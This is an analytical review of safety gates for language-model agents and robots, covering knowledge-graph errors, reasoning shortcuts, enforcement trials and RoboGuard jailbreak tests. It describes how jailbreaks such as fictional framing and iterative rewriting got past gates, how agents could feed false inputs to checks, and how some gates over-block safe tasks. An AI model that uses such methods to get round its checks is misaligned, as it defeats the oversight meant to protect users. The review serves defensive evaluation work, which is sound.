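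| How the graph was made | Measured accuracy of its facts |
|---|---|
| General model reading diabetes papers | 40.2%, or 55.6% after cleaning |
| GraphMERT reading the same papers | 69.8%, or 76.9% after cleaning |
| GPT-4.1's parametric knowledge | 75.5%, with another 5.0% plausible |

The projects measured accuracy in different ways and covered different subjects, so the rows are only roughly comparable. Belova and colleagues advise against using graphs generated by language models in medicine, law and other high-stakes fields. For example, the graph from GPT-4.1 has 100 million triples, and at its measured error rate of 19.5%, about 19.5 million of them are false.

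These figures are about false triples among those present, and we can infer little from them about missing ones. Missing triples matter more for the allergy rule, which needs both Ana's allergy and the drug's group to detect a conflict. If each fact had a 90% chance of being present, independently of the other, the gate would catch only 81% of conflicts.

Software that builds a graph must also decide when two names refer to the same thing. Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski (2026), in *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale*, built a graph of 38.4 million triples, mainly from GPT-5.1's parametric knowledge. They checked 100 matches between a new name and an existing entry, and 9 were wrong. When the names were identical, 2 of 100 matches were wrong. In a hospital, merging two patients would give each the other's allergies, and the gate would refuse some safe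 orders. Splitting one patient into two entries is more dangerous, because Ana's allergy could be in one entry and her order in the other. Hu and colleagues found no such split among 100 pairs of entries with the same name.

Anyone who can edit a graph, or the documents from which software builds it, can also plant false facts on purpose.

### Harms without a rule

An example from Vijay and Ethiraj shows how a gate can look effective without having a rule against the harm. When a network connection slows down, GPT-4, working without the gate, restarts the equipment that manages phones' connections, which would cause an outage across the network at a busy time. In the G-SPEC version, the telecoms model proposes rerouting the traffic, and the gate approves it. The gate never checks the restart, and none of the rules printed in the paper clearly forbids one. The better outcome may therefore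 come entirely from the model's proposal.

Vijay and Ethiraj acknowledge that harms outside their ontology remain a risk. They also attribute their perfect test scores to using a closed set of known constraints, and expect lower scores in real networks.

It is hard to know how much a set of rules leaves out. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* used an automated hazard analysis to generate 5,138 candidate rules for a medical records agent. To keep the work manageable, the researchers took a random 4% of them, had a language model condense these into 77, and kept 20 at random. They split these 20 into simpler requirements and added the results to 50 that a model had written separately. Many of the 5,138 probably overlapped, but nobody checked what the discarded ones would have prevented.

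The researchers also did not build ten enforceable medical rules because they lacked the expert knowledge, such as the right dosage units for each drug. Without a rule on units, a gate could pass an order for 500 grams of a drug instead of 500 milligrams. A graph of drug facts would help because the logic is simple and only the information is missing.

A rule can also exist but fail to match the policy because of an error in translation.

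### Symbols with the wrong meaning

Even a simple comparison can depend on the model to supply the right input. One check in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* allows an airline agent to cancel a ticket only if the user's ID matches the ticket owner's. The tool originally took just the ticket number, so the researchers added a field for the user's ID, which the model fills in. If the model enters the owner's ID when someone else is asking, the IDs match and the cancellation goes through. Taking the user's ID from the login system would prevent this.

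Facts that come from perception add more doubt. In the robot example, a vision model reads the screw's thread size as M3 with a confidence of 0.70, and the design files give the hole's size as M3. The planner's query about whether the two are compatible simply returns "True". Wickramarachchi and colleagues keep the source and confidence of each fact so that the planner can hold back when confidence is low, but someone still has to choose the confidence threshold.

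The problem is harder to detect when a network learns the symbols from the rules. The network can learn a reasoning shortcut, getting the right answers and satisfying the rules while attaching the wrong meanings to the symbols. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023) defines a shortcut as a network that fits its training data as well as possible but whose concepts don't match the true ones. Shortcuts can occur with any symbolic rules, whether or not a graph stores them.

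Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, give a small example with handwritten digits. The network sees pairs of digits and learns only from their sums. Its training data contain a 4 and a 5, with the answer 9, and a 3 and a 2, with the answer 5. Suppose the network reads the digits like this:

| Digit in the picture | Network's reading |
|---|---|
| 2 | 4 |
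| 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 6 |

It then calculates 3 + 6 = 9 and 1 + 4 = 5. Both answers are correct, and so is the rule of addition. But given a 2 and a 5, the network will output 10 instead of 7.

The same thing can happen in a self-driving car that learns to stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. A network that labels pedestrians as red lights still makes the car stop at all the right times. But if engineers reuse the network with a new rule that lets the car pass a red light in an emergency when there are no pedestrians, the car will drive on when a person steps into the road during an emergency, because the network reports a red light and no pedestrian. Formal verification would not help, because a proof that the car always stops when the symbol "pedestrian" is true would not cover a person whom the network labels as a red light.

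*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries in the rules. "Pedestrian or red light" means the same in either order, so training on that rule alone cannot teach a network to distinguish the two. A network may also satisfy a rule without learning a concept in it. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) describes networks that satisfy constraints trivially. For example, a network that never reports a pedestrian can never break the rule "if there is a pedestrian, stop".

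The most direct remedy is for people to label the concepts in the training data, marking which images contain pedestrians and which contain red lights. This is expensive, and in the worst case every combination of concepts needs labels. Better-chosen examples can also help. In the digit task, adding the examples 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 forces the network to read all four digits correctly.

Marconato and colleagues also suggest training on a second task, such as multiplying the digits. This rules out the shortcut in the table, because 3 × 6 is not 20. But if training uses only the two original pairs, a network that swaps 4 with 5 and 2 with 3 would still get every sum and product right. For the car, engineers could add a rule that red and green lights are never on together. Pedestrians sometimes appear when the light is green, so a network that labels pedestrians as red lights would break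 this rule.

Another method, called bears, leaves the shortcuts in place but helps users spot them. It trains 5 to 10 networks, encouraging them to learn different meanings for the concepts that all give correct answers. Where the networks disagree about a concept, users know not to trust it.

None of these is a general solution. Marconato and colleagues compare ten remedies, four of which researchers had tried on a realistic driving task. None of the four, which included labelling the concepts directly, prevented all shortcuts on that task.

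Gates on tool calls mostly avoid this problem because each call puts the drug and the patient in named fields. Language models also learn ordinary words from enormous amounts of text, so they are unlikely to confuse an allergy with a pregnancy just because both lead to a refusal. But Marconato and colleagues cite a study in which language models invented poorly grounded symbols for a task and still scored well. Whether these models have reasoning shortcuts in the strict sense is an open question.

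### When the checker fails

A checker can fail without a visible error. G-SPEC's freshness rule uses SPARQL, a standard query language for graphs, to subtract each record's timestamp from the current time. SPARQL 1.1 does not define subtraction for dates, although some query engines add it. On the others, the subtraction fails, the filter discards the record, and the query returns no stale records. The gate would then pass every old record. Developers can find such faults by planting a stale record and checking whether the gate rejects it.

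For some rules, no checker can be both sound and precise, meaning that it blocks everything that breaks the rule and nothing else. Suppose a hospital forbids any program that would delete patient records when it runs. Amer and colleagues use a classic result about the limits of computation to show that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether it will perform a harmful action. A checker can still block every harmful program, but it will then also block infinitely many harmless ones.

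The hospital can avoid the problem by letting the program run and stopping it if it tries to delete a record. It could also accept only programs that finish within a known number of steps, and test each one by running it. The theorem is about possible programs and does not predict how often a checker will make mistakes in practice. But it is a reason to check actions as they happen instead of judging the text that requests them.

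### How much harm gets through

A calculation with invented numbers shows how gaps in the premises combine. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 proposals, of which 10% are harmful. The rules cover 80% of the harmful proposals, and grounding is right for 95% of the covered ones. All the other premises hold, and every grounding error lets a harmful proposal through.

| Harmful proposals | Number | Result |
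|---|---|---|
| No rule covers the harm | 200 | Allowed |
| A rule covers it, but grounding is wrong | 40 | Allowed |
| A rule covers it, and grounding is right | 760 | Blocked |

The gate therefore allows 240 harmful actions, or 2.4% of all proposals. With h for the harmful share, c for coverage and g for the accuracy of grounding, the formula is

harmful and allowed = h × (1 − c × g) = 0.10 × (1 − 0.80 × 0.95) = 0.024

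Perfect grounding would reduce the result only to 2.0%. Raising coverage to 90% instead would reduce it to 1.45%, and a model that made half as many harmful proposals would reduce it to 1.2% with no change to the gate. The other premises can be added as further factors. If only 98% of the harmful proposals went through the gate, and the graph had the right facts for 90% of the covered ones, the result would be 3.3%.

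A test that counts only broken rules would make the gate look much better. It would miss the 200 harms that no rule covers and find at most 40 violations, a rate of 0.4%. If the test also used the gate's own grounding, it would find no violations.

The calculation assumes that harmful proposals are ordinary mistakes. An attacker would look for the 200 cases that no rule covers. Amer and colleagues give a lower limit for the expected loss from attacks, which holds however rarely the gate errs in normal use:

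expected loss per use ≥ α × σ × λ

Here α is the chance that the user is an attacker, σ is the chance that the attacker gets a forbidden output past the gate, and λ is the smallest loss this would cause. If 1% of users are attackers, half of them succeed and each success costs at least $10,000, the expected loss is at least $50 per use. A sound gate makes σ zero, but only for outputs that the policy forbids.

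### Rules, harm and the case for a narrow guarantee

Even perfect enforcement would guarantee only compliance with the rules. Amer and colleagues stress that refusals can also do harm by withholding a warning or a remedy. If the gate wrongly blocked 3% of the 9,000 harmless proposals in the invented example, it would delay treatment for 270 patients, compared with the 240 harmful actions it would allow. Which group suffers more depends on what happens to the patients, which a count of violations doesn't measure.

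Defenders of symbolic checks reply that even a narrow guarantee is more than a statistical filter can offer. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* argues that a company that could lose heavily from a single incident needs to know whether it can rule out certain actions, even under attack, not just how an agent usually behaves.

The difference is clearest when an attacker can keep trying. If a filter misses 1% of harmful requests and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of 300 attempts gets through is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. A gate with the correct facts about Ana will refuse amoxicillin all 300 times.

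This argument is strong for actions with clear fields and reliable records. It is much weaker when a language model determines the facts of the case, because an attacker can try 300 wordings on that model, and the fixed rule will apply to whatever facts result. The paper judges that symbolic checks could enforce 74% of the requirements it examined. The rest include rules against unsupported statements, for which it recommends a statistical check.

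## Trials with the rules switched on and off

The most thorough of these trials is in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, by Yining Hong and four colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University. They reviewed the tests researchers use for agent safety, worked out which written requirements a program could enforce, and then ran agents with and without enforcement. Their rules are ordinary program checks and don't use a knowledge graph. A separate group of robot trials uses knowledge graphs to describe the rooms and objects around the robot.

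### Benchmarks that state no rules

A benchmark is a standard set of test tasks. Hong and colleagues searched papers from January 2022 to March 2026 and found 80 benchmarks for the security or safety of agents that use tools. They sorted these by what each one tells the agent about safe behaviour:

| What the benchmark tells the agent | Number of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 49 (61%) |
| Broad goals, with words such as "unsafe" or "private" left undefined | 19 (24%) |
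| Verifiable rules that apply to all its tasks | 5 (6%) |
| Verifiable rules that apply to a single task | 2 (3%) |
| Unclear | 5 (6%) |

So 68 of the 80, or 85%, state no requirement that anyone could verify from the agent's actions. In AgentHarm, for example, the agent must refuse to forge a passport without being told to put safety ahead of the user's request. Most people would guess that it should refuse, but other expectations are harder to guess. In one task in CRMArena-Pro, which simulates office work with customer records, the agent must refuse on privacy grounds to answer a question about whether a sales lead qualifies. In another task, it must answer almost the same question, so no single rule could satisfy both.

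A symbolic check can enforce only rules that someone has written down, and few benchmarks include them, so developers have had few places to test their checks. Such rules can be written for some agents. All five benchmarks with general verifiable rules involve agents with a narrow job and a short list of tools, and four of the five are about customer service. Another 20 benchmarks also involve specialised agents but lack such rules.

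### Which requirements a program can enforce

Hong and colleagues chose three benchmarks for closer study: the airline tasks in τ²-bench, CAR-bench (which tests a car's voice assistant), and MedAgentBench. The first two came with written policies, but MedAgentBench had none, so they had language models write one. The researchers set aside policy sentences that weren't requirements on the agent and judged whether a program could enforce each of the others.

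| Benchmark | Requirements | Enforceable by a program |
|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench (airline) | 51 | 42 (82%) |
| CAR-bench | 18 | 17 (94%) |
| MedAgentBench | 57 | 34 (60%) |
| Total | 126 | 93 (74%) |

Simple checks are enough for 88 of the 93 (95%). The other five, all medical, depend on the order of the agent's actions or on where information flows.

The 33 requirements that a program could not enforce fall into four kinds:

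- Persona and style, such as a medical assistant keeping a neutral tone.
- Not hallucinating, such as giving only information that came from the user or a tool.
- Following a procedure, such as asking for a customer's details before asking about the trip.
- Common sense, such as not offering compensation unless the customer explicitly asks, since someone has to judge what counts as asking.

Designers can make some of these enforceable by using a cruder rule. Hong and colleagues suggest blocking the compensation tool until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". That is easy to check, but a customer who wrote "please pay me for the delay" would get nothing. Designers could also split the booking agent into a smaller agent for each stage, which would enforce the procedure but would require rebuilding the system.

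The 74% is a share of requirements. We can infer little from it about the share of harm, because a rule about which flights a customer may cancel counts as much as one that prevents an overdose.

### Results by benchmark and model

The trial used 50 airline tasks, 100 car tasks and 300 medical tasks. GPT-4o and GPT-5 each did the airline tasks, and GPT-5 did the rest. Another language model played the user. The agent's prompt contained the full policy in every run.

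The researchers also generated 391 harder medical tasks, in which the user tries to manipulate the agent into breaking a particular rule. They ran only 50 of these because of the cost.

The medical tasks had two versions without enforcement. In one, the agent had the benchmark's original general tools, and in the other, it had the eight specific tools that replaced them. The version with enforcement added checks to those eight tools.

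| Tasks | Model | Runs that broke a rule, enforcement off | Runs that could not be classified | Tasks completed, enforcement off → on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | GPT-4o | 52% | 0% | 36% → 48% |
| Airline | GPT-5 | 20% | 10% | 68% → 70% |
| Car | GPT-5 | 21% | Does not apply | 59% → 72% |
| Medical, specific tools | GPT-5 | 23% | 0.3% | 59% → 67% |
| Medical, general tools | GPT-5 | 39% | 9.7% | 64% → 67% |
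| Manipulative medical, specific tools | GPT-5 | 62% | 4% | Not measured |
| Manipulative medical, general tools | GPT-5 | 78% | 4% | Not measured |

With enforcement on, the reported violation rate is 0% in every case.

Task completion rose in every comparison, but only two of the gains were statistically significant (both p < 0.01). One was on the car tasks, and the other was on the medical tasks when compared with the same eight tools without checks. The airline gains could easily be due to chance (p = 0.18 for GPT-4o and p = 1.00 for GPT-5, which completed one more task out of 50).

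The medical gain is smaller when measured against the original, general tools. Switching from general to specific tools lowered completion from 64% to 59%, and adding the checks then raised it to 67%. The overall improvement of three points is not statistically significant (p = 0.27). Even without enforced rules, the specific tools cut the violation rate from 39% to 23%, although nearly a tenth of the runs with general tools could not be classified.

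Hong and colleagues read the records of the runs to find out why blocking might help. When a check blocks an action, it stops the agent from finishing with the wrong result. It also returns a message identifying the requirement the action would have broken, so the agent can try something permitted. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it. Part of the gain may come simply from preventing forbidden changes, because some tasks count as failures if the agent makes one. Testing a check that returns only "denied" would show how much the explanations matter.

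### Why the violation rate is zero

The 0% is true by construction, because when enforcement was on, the checks rejected any action they counted as a violation. Hong and colleagues did not measure violations in those runs. When enforcement was off, the same checks ran in the background and recorded each violation but let the action go ahead.

Suppose the airline's check on cancellations overlooked flights that had already departed. Even with enforcement on, the agent could cancel a departed flight and get the passenger a refund. The software would not record this as a violation whether enforcement was on or off. It would still report a violation rate of 0% with enforcement on, because it uses the same faulty check to block actions and to count violations.

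The count of zero violations covers only the 23 of 57 medical requirements for which the researchers built checks. A wrong dosage unit, for example, had no check, so it would not have counted as a violation in either condition.

CAR-bench's own score for following the policy, which depends partly on a language model's judgement, rose from 0.83 to 0.97 with enforcement on (p < 0.01). About 17 of the 100 tasks broke the policy without enforcement and about 3 with it. This is better evidence than the zero, which came from the gate's own checks, but it still measures compliance with the same policy rather than harm to drivers.

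The trial is most informative about how often models break rules when nothing stops them, but even these figures are approximate. Some of the checks need information that the original tools don't collect, such as the ID of the user who wants to cancel a ticket. To get it without influencing the agent, the software paused the run, went back one step and showed the model a version of the tool with the extra field. It recorded the model's entry and resumed the original run. If the model could not fill in the field, the run counted as unsafe, even though the action may have been permissible. If the model would not repeat its original call after several tries, the run was left unclassified. GPT-5's violation rate on the airline tasks could therefore be anywhere from 20% to 30%, before accounting for sampling error in a sample of 50.

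Blocking by the gates did not make the agents much less useful on any of the trial's three benchmarks. A small loss is still possible on the airline tasks, because 50 tasks are too few to detect a difference of a few percentage points.

### What the trial implies for graphs

These results support enforcing rules but not using knowledge graphs to do it, since ordinary code produced the same 0% violation rate that a graph-based gate would. When a graph-based system breaks none of its own rules, as G-SPEC's developers reported of theirs, the result comes from blocking violations and is not evidence in favour of the graph.

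The benchmarks favour plain code because most of their rules concern one record at a time. A fair test of graphs would need tasks whose rules depend on the connections among many things. Robotics is a natural place to look for such tasks, because whether a robot's action is safe often depends on what is nearby.

### RoboGuard

Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, describe RoboGuard, a gate for robots that use a language model to plan. The robot builds a map of its surroundings in the form of a graph, which it updates as it explores. The nodes are regions and objects. A link between two regions means that the robot can travel from one to the other, and a link between an object and a region means that the robot can reach the object from there. For example, the graph might contain these facts:

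- hall, connected to, construction area
- construction area, connected to, laboratory
- worker, reachable from, hall

RoboGuard starts from three general rules: respect privacy, do not harm anyone and avoid hazardous areas. A language model uses these rules, the graph and a list of the robot's commands to write specific constraints in temporal logic. One might be "never go to the construction area". The model is not given the user's request, so a malicious user cannot word a request to remove a constraint. A fixed program then checks the planned actions one by one against the constraints and, if the plan breaks any, replaces it with one that complies.

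The graph is therefore a reference for the model that writes the constraints. The rules are not in the graph, and the program that checks the plan doesn't follow the graph's links.

The main tests used jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to do things it would normally refuse. Ravichandran and colleagues wrote ten versions of each of seven harmful requests, such as blocking an emergency exit or driving into a person. They tried each version in three kinds of simulated surroundings, for 210 trials per type of attack. GPT-4o did the planning and wrote the constraints.

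| Type of request | Harmful plans carried out without RoboGuard | With RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Request inside a fictional film scene | 82.3% | 0.9% |
| RoboPAIR, in which a model keeps rewriting the request until it works | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| RoboPAIR with full access to RoboGuard's constraints and map | Not applicable | 5.2% |

RoboGuard did not interfere with any of the harmless tasks, such as counting chairs. In tests on a real wheeled robot, 35 harmful requests rewritten by RoboPAIR all succeeded without RoboGuard and all failed with it. The result is strong, but 35 failures in a row would not be surprising even if the attacks' true success rate against RoboGuard were 8%.

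A plan counts as harmful if it carries out the attacker's request, even if it satisfies every constraint that RoboGuard wrote, so these figures were not guaranteed in advance, unlike the zero in the Carnegie Mellon trial. The developers proved that the checking program always enforces the constraints, so the remaining failures come from missing or wrong constraints. In some tests, for instance, the model had to recognise that a hammer could be a weapon.

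The quality of the constraints depends heavily on the model that writes them. In one simulated environment, attacks succeeded 4.3% of the time when the model reasoned step by step before writing the constraints, and 12.8% of the time when the developers turned that reasoning off. The rate rose to 25.7% when they also made the model's output more random.

The seven harmful requests also match the three rules closely. Secret surveillance, for example, falls under privacy, and entering a restricted zone falls under hazardous areas. The rules therefore cover nearly all the harmful requests in the test by design, and they would cover a smaller share in a real building.

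### Outside tests of RoboGuard

RoboGuard did less well when other researchers tested it. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared six gates in a simulated home, using 300 harmful instructions, each disguised by five types of attack, and 300 safe ones. The benchmark scored harm without relying on any gate's own rules. Where possible, it compared the final state of the objects in the simulator with a dangerous state defined in advance. Otherwise, GPT-4o judged whether the harmful outcome had occurred.

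The table gives averages over the five attacks. The last two columns are for DeepSeek-V3.2 as the planner.

| Gate | How it decides | Harm done, GPT-4o planner | Harm done, DeepSeek planner | Harmful requests it acted on | Safe requests it blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 47.7% | 41.9% | – | – |
| AgentSpec | Fixed rules, checked before each action | 35.6% | 31.6% | 20.1% | 3.7% |
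| RoboGuard | A model writes constraints and a program checks the plan | 23.9% | 23.7% | 7.3% | 3.3% |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision, text only | A classifier reads the request | 20.1% | 17.7% | 59.7% | 2.7% |
| MADRA | Several models debate the request | 13.4% | 24.6% | 52.1% | 5.7% |
| RoboSafe | Model-written conditions, checked before each action | 5.8% | 15.1% | 77.5% | 74.9% |

RoboGuard halved the harm with the GPT-4o planner, a much smaller reduction than the drop from 92% to 2% in its developers' tests. Part of the difference probably comes from the setting. The developers designed their rules and map for a robot that drives around and inspects things, whereas the simulated agent has 17 household skills and can start fires or ruin appliances.

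Some of RoboGuard's benefit is also hard to explain. With the DeepSeek planner, it intervened in only 7.3% of the harmful runs, yet the rate of harm fell by 18 percentage points. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to RoboGuard requesting a new plan after it rejects one. But replanning can't account for the whole drop if, by their own measure, RoboGuard did not intervene in the other 92.7% of runs. Something else about adding RoboGuard must have made the agent less likely to complete the harmful tasks.

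RoboSafe allowed the least harm, but mainly by blocking almost everything. With the GPT-4o planner, it intervened on 92.8% of the harmful requests and 91.0% of the safe ones, so it barely distinguished between them. The agent completed 11.3% of its safe tasks with RoboSafe and 64.8% without it. The paper that introduced the system, *RoboSafe* (2025), had reported far better protection than other gates and attributed the others' weakness to static rules. The outside trial confirms the strong protection, but in this setting RoboSafe blocked too many safe tasks to be practical.

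The comparison with Llama Guard weakens the case for symbolic rules. This classifier has no explicit rules or map, but it allowed less harm and blocked fewer safe requests than RoboGuard and AgentSpec. However, when an attack rewrote the request in innocent words, Llama Guard missed two thirds of the cases. With the GPT-4o planner, this attack led to harm in 24.8% of runs with Llama Guard and 15.8% with RoboGuard, which checks only the plan and ignores the request's wording. With the DeepSeek planner, the two rates were about equal.

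*Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* (Taheri, Taban and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on RoboGuard's 70 harmful requests, and RoboGuard let four through (5.7%). The paper also tested it on 97 new, longer instructions, most of which combine legitimate chores with one dangerous step. RoboGuard let the dangerous step through in 9 of these and handled only 16 correctly, because it cannot remove one step and keep the rest. A model that judged the whole plan and asked for revisions did about as well, letting through 3 of the 70 requests and 14 of the 97, and handling 18 of the 97 correctly.

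Taheri and colleagues traced every harmful plan that passed RoboGuard to a constraint the model had written incorrectly. In one case, the robot was told to leave an oven on with its door open, and RoboGuard's model wrote a constraint that forbade turning the oven *off*. In another, an attacker wanted the robot to move a carbon monoxide detector from its outlet to a closet. The model's constraints forbade switching the detector off but not unplugging it, and one required the detector to end up in the closet, so the fixed program enforced the attacker's goal.

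Their own system, RuleGraph, let no attacks through, handled 81 of the 97 long instructions correctly and completed all 40 safe instructions. The "graph" in its name is a network of planning steps, each responsible for one or more safety rules. The rules are in plain language, and a language model decides whether a plan follows them. Fixed code checks only whether the robot could physically carry out the plan. The best result in this comparison therefore came from splitting the work among many model calls, not from a symbolic safety check. However, Taheri and colleagues designed the test around the problem their system solves, and another model labelled the outcomes before people checked them.

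### A route through the construction area

RoboGuard's check can fail even when the constraints are right. Suppose the model has written the constraint "never go to the construction area", and the robot's plan is a single command, "go to the laboratory". The plan passes because it doesn't mention the construction area, but the only route to the laboratory goes through it, so the robot enters the area anyway.

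Das, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *GARV*, found this problem when they tested RoboGuard with SPINE, the planner RoboGuard's developers had used in their experiments. They ran 14 cases on four maps, and the model wrote the correct constraint for every map. RoboGuard accepted five safe plans and blocked two unsafe ones, but it also accepted two plans whose routes crossed the construction area. The other five checks failed with an error because SPINE and RoboGuard used different formats for the "inspect" command.

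The graph already contained the information needed to catch the two unsafe plans. GARV uses it to work out which regions the robot will pass through and adds them to the plan before the check. In a separate set of test cases, this exposed all 12 hidden hazards and raised no false alarms in 14 safe cases.

This rule needs links, because the danger depends on a path through the map and not on any single fact, but it doesn't need elaborate logic. Das and colleagues also tried deleting the forbidden region from the map and finding the shortest remaining route. In 90 tests with a fixed forbidden region, this simpler method found a safe route whenever GARV did, and the routes were equally short. GARV's fuller method is useful for rules that depend on what happened earlier, such as allowing the robot into an area only after it has passed a checkpoint. Any such proof holds only if the robot takes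 the planned route and the map is up to date.

### A graph as the robot's memory

A robot with one camera can lose track of a hazard once it is out of view. *Safe Task Planning with Long-Term Graph Memory for Embodied Agents* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that sees a power strip next to a plant, fetches a watering can, and then waters the plant with the power strip out of view. The paper's system, SafeMem, stores each object the robot has seen in a graph, along with relations such as "near" and "on". Before each action, a language model reads the graph and predicts possible hazards. If it finds one, SafeMem has the planner propose a different action.

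Li and colleagues also ran the system without the graph, which makes this an unusually direct test of it. The benchmark defines its own safety goals for each task, and a run counts as a safe success only if it completes the task and meets these goals. GPT-4o did the planning and hazard prediction.

| System | Tasks completed | Tasks completed safely |
|---|---|---|
| Planner alone | 59% | 0% |
| Planner with hazard prediction but no graph | 75% | 21% |
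| SafeMem | 79% | 59% |

The graph nearly tripled the rate of safe completion, but the test was small. Every score for the four kinds of hazard is a multiple of one sixth, which suggests only a handful of tasks for each. Without the graph, the hazard predictor had only the camera's current view. The experiment therefore shows that remembering objects out of view, such as the power strip, helps, and a plain written list of objects might have worked too. The graph served as a reference, and no fixed rule blocked any action.

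Wickramarachchi and colleagues' design for the screw-fastening robot uses a fuller knowledge graph, but they report no trial of it.

RoboGuard's developers have since explored ways to do without a prepared map. In *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues, 2026), a model identifies unsafe areas from camera images, such as the floor around a wet-floor sign, and software keeps the robot out of them. The developers argue that nobody can write precise rules in advance for places the robot has never seen. The safety guarantee becomes probabilistic, however, because the model may miss the sign.

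### Scoring harm separately

Trials are more convincing when the people who define harm are not the people who write the gate's rules. *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (2026), from ETH Zurich, describes a clean way to do this. The model plans from a version of the task that describes the goal and the available actions but leaves out the dangers. A fixed program then tests the plan against a second version that includes the dangers, and classifies it as impossible, possible but unsafe, or safe. Because no model judges the result, the same plan always gets the same verdict.

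An experimenter could test a gate in the same way, as long as its rules came from someone who had not seen the list of dangers. The score would then include harms that the rules fail to cover. The benchmarks that state no rules could serve a similar purpose. They are unfair to an agent because it has to guess what the designers wanted, but they measure outcomes that the gate's developers did not choose.

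### How far the results apply to newer models

None of the models in these trials was among the best available in late 2026. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and GPT-5 from 2025, and even the robot trials published in October 2026 relied mainly on GPT-4o. The violation rates with enforcement off are therefore the figures most likely to be out of date. GPT-5 broke the airline's rules in 20% of runs, compared with 52% for GPT-4o. Another drop of the same proportion would bring the rate to about 8%, but two models tested on 50 tasks don't establish a trend.

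The benefit to task completion may shrink as well. Enforcement raised GPT-4o's success on the airline tasks by 12 points and GPT-5's by 2. Neither gain was significant, but the pattern makes sense because a gate has fewer mistakes to correct when the model breaks fewer rules.

The zero violation rate doesn't depend on the model, as long as every action goes through the checks and the model cannot tamper with them or supply false inputs. Newer models are better at finding ways around obstacles, so meeting those conditions takes more care than it did with GPT-4o. Averages over ordinary users can also mislead. With the same tools and written policy, GPT-5 broke a rule in 23% of the normal medical runs and 62% of the manipulative ones.

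A stronger model should make RoboGuard less likely to forbid turning an oven off when the danger is leaving it on, but attackers can use stronger models too. In the one test with a newer model, Taheri and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite throughout, and 7 of the 70 attacks got past RoboGuard, up from 4. That difference could be due to chance, and Flash-Lite is a small, cheap model, so the result is weak evidence of what the strongest models would do.

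## Removing one part at a time and dividing the credit

A trial that switches a whole safeguard on and off does not show which part caused the effect, so researchers usually run an ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a system to see what changes. One ablation tested G-SPEC, which repairs faults in 5G networks and tries each plan on a copy of a knowledge graph before running it. Based on the results, Vijay and Ethiraj credit 68% of G-SPEC's safety gain to validation against the graph, 24% to the SHACL rules and 8% to the specialised language model. The paper's own figures don't support these shares, which would otherwise be strong evidence for graphs.

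### The G-SPEC experiment

Vijay and Ethiraj simulated the core of a 5G network with an open-source program, Open5GS, and described it in a knowledge graph with 450 nodes and 1,200 links. They generated 500 synthetic faults: 150 cases of overloaded data-forwarding equipment, 150 failed links, 100 network slices that missed their promised level of service and 100 inconsistencies in the network's state. Experts had checked the 88 SHACL rules by hand. The planner was TSLAM-4B, a 4-billion-weight model published by NetoAI, where both researchers work.

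The baselines were GPT-4 and a fine-tuned version of it, both without a gate. GPT-4 was already an old model when the paper appeared in December 2025.

| Outcome | GPT-4 | Fine-tuned GPT-4 | G-SPEC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults repaired | 82.4% | 86.8% | 94.1% |
| Hallucinations, such as naming equipment that does not exist | 14.6% | 8.2% | 0.2% |
| Safety violations | 8.2% | 2.1% | 0.0% |

G-SPEC did best on every outcome, but it differs from both baselines in its model as well as its gate. The paper doesn't test TSLAM-4B alone, so readers can't tell how often the specialised model would have broken the rules without a gate. Without that test, the paper can't establish its conclusion that even a good specialised model needs validation against a graph.

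For the ablation, the researchers removed one part at a time:

| Version | Faults repaired | Hallucinations | Safety violations | Time for the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 94.1% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 142 ms |
| Without graph validation | 76.2% | 8.4% | 7.8% | 12 ms |
| Without SHACL rules | 89.3% | 1.2% | 2.3% | 18 ms |
| Without the specialised model | 86.8% | 8.2% | 2.1% | 138 ms |

### Checking the 68%

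The paper gives no formula for its shares. The obvious method is to add up the harm done by each removal and divide. For safety violations, the three increases are 7.8, 2.3 and 2.1 points, or 12.2 in total, and the graph's share is 7.8/12.2, or 64%. The same method can be applied to the other two outcomes:

| Basis for the shares | Graph | Rules | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The paper's claim | 68% | 24% | 8% |
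| Safety violations | 64% | 19% | 17% |
| Faults repaired | 60% | 16% | 24% |
| Hallucinations | 48% | 6% | 47% |

None of the three outcomes gives a credit split of 68, 24 and 8. The graph gets the most credit on all three, though only slightly more than the model on hallucinations.

The row without the specialised model has a more serious problem. Its three outcomes exactly match those of fine-tuned GPT-4 with no gate, yet the checking time of 138 milliseconds suggests that the gate was on. A working gate rejects any plan that breaks a rule, whichever model wrote it, so this version should have had no violations. Either the row repeats the baseline, or the gate ran and failed to block violations. If it repeats the baseline, it shows the effect of removing the model, the graph and the rules together, so the 2.1 points cannot be the model's contribution alone. With the gate on, the model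 should contribute nothing to preventing violations, which would leave the graph with 77% of the credit and the rules with 23%.

The figure of 68% also appears in the paper's analysis of the failures that G-SPEC prevented. Of these, 68% were forbidden connections between pieces of equipment, which the paper says SHACL blocked, and 32% were references to equipment no longer in the network. The paper therefore credits the graph with 68% in one place and the rules with 68% in another, without explaining how the two figures are related.

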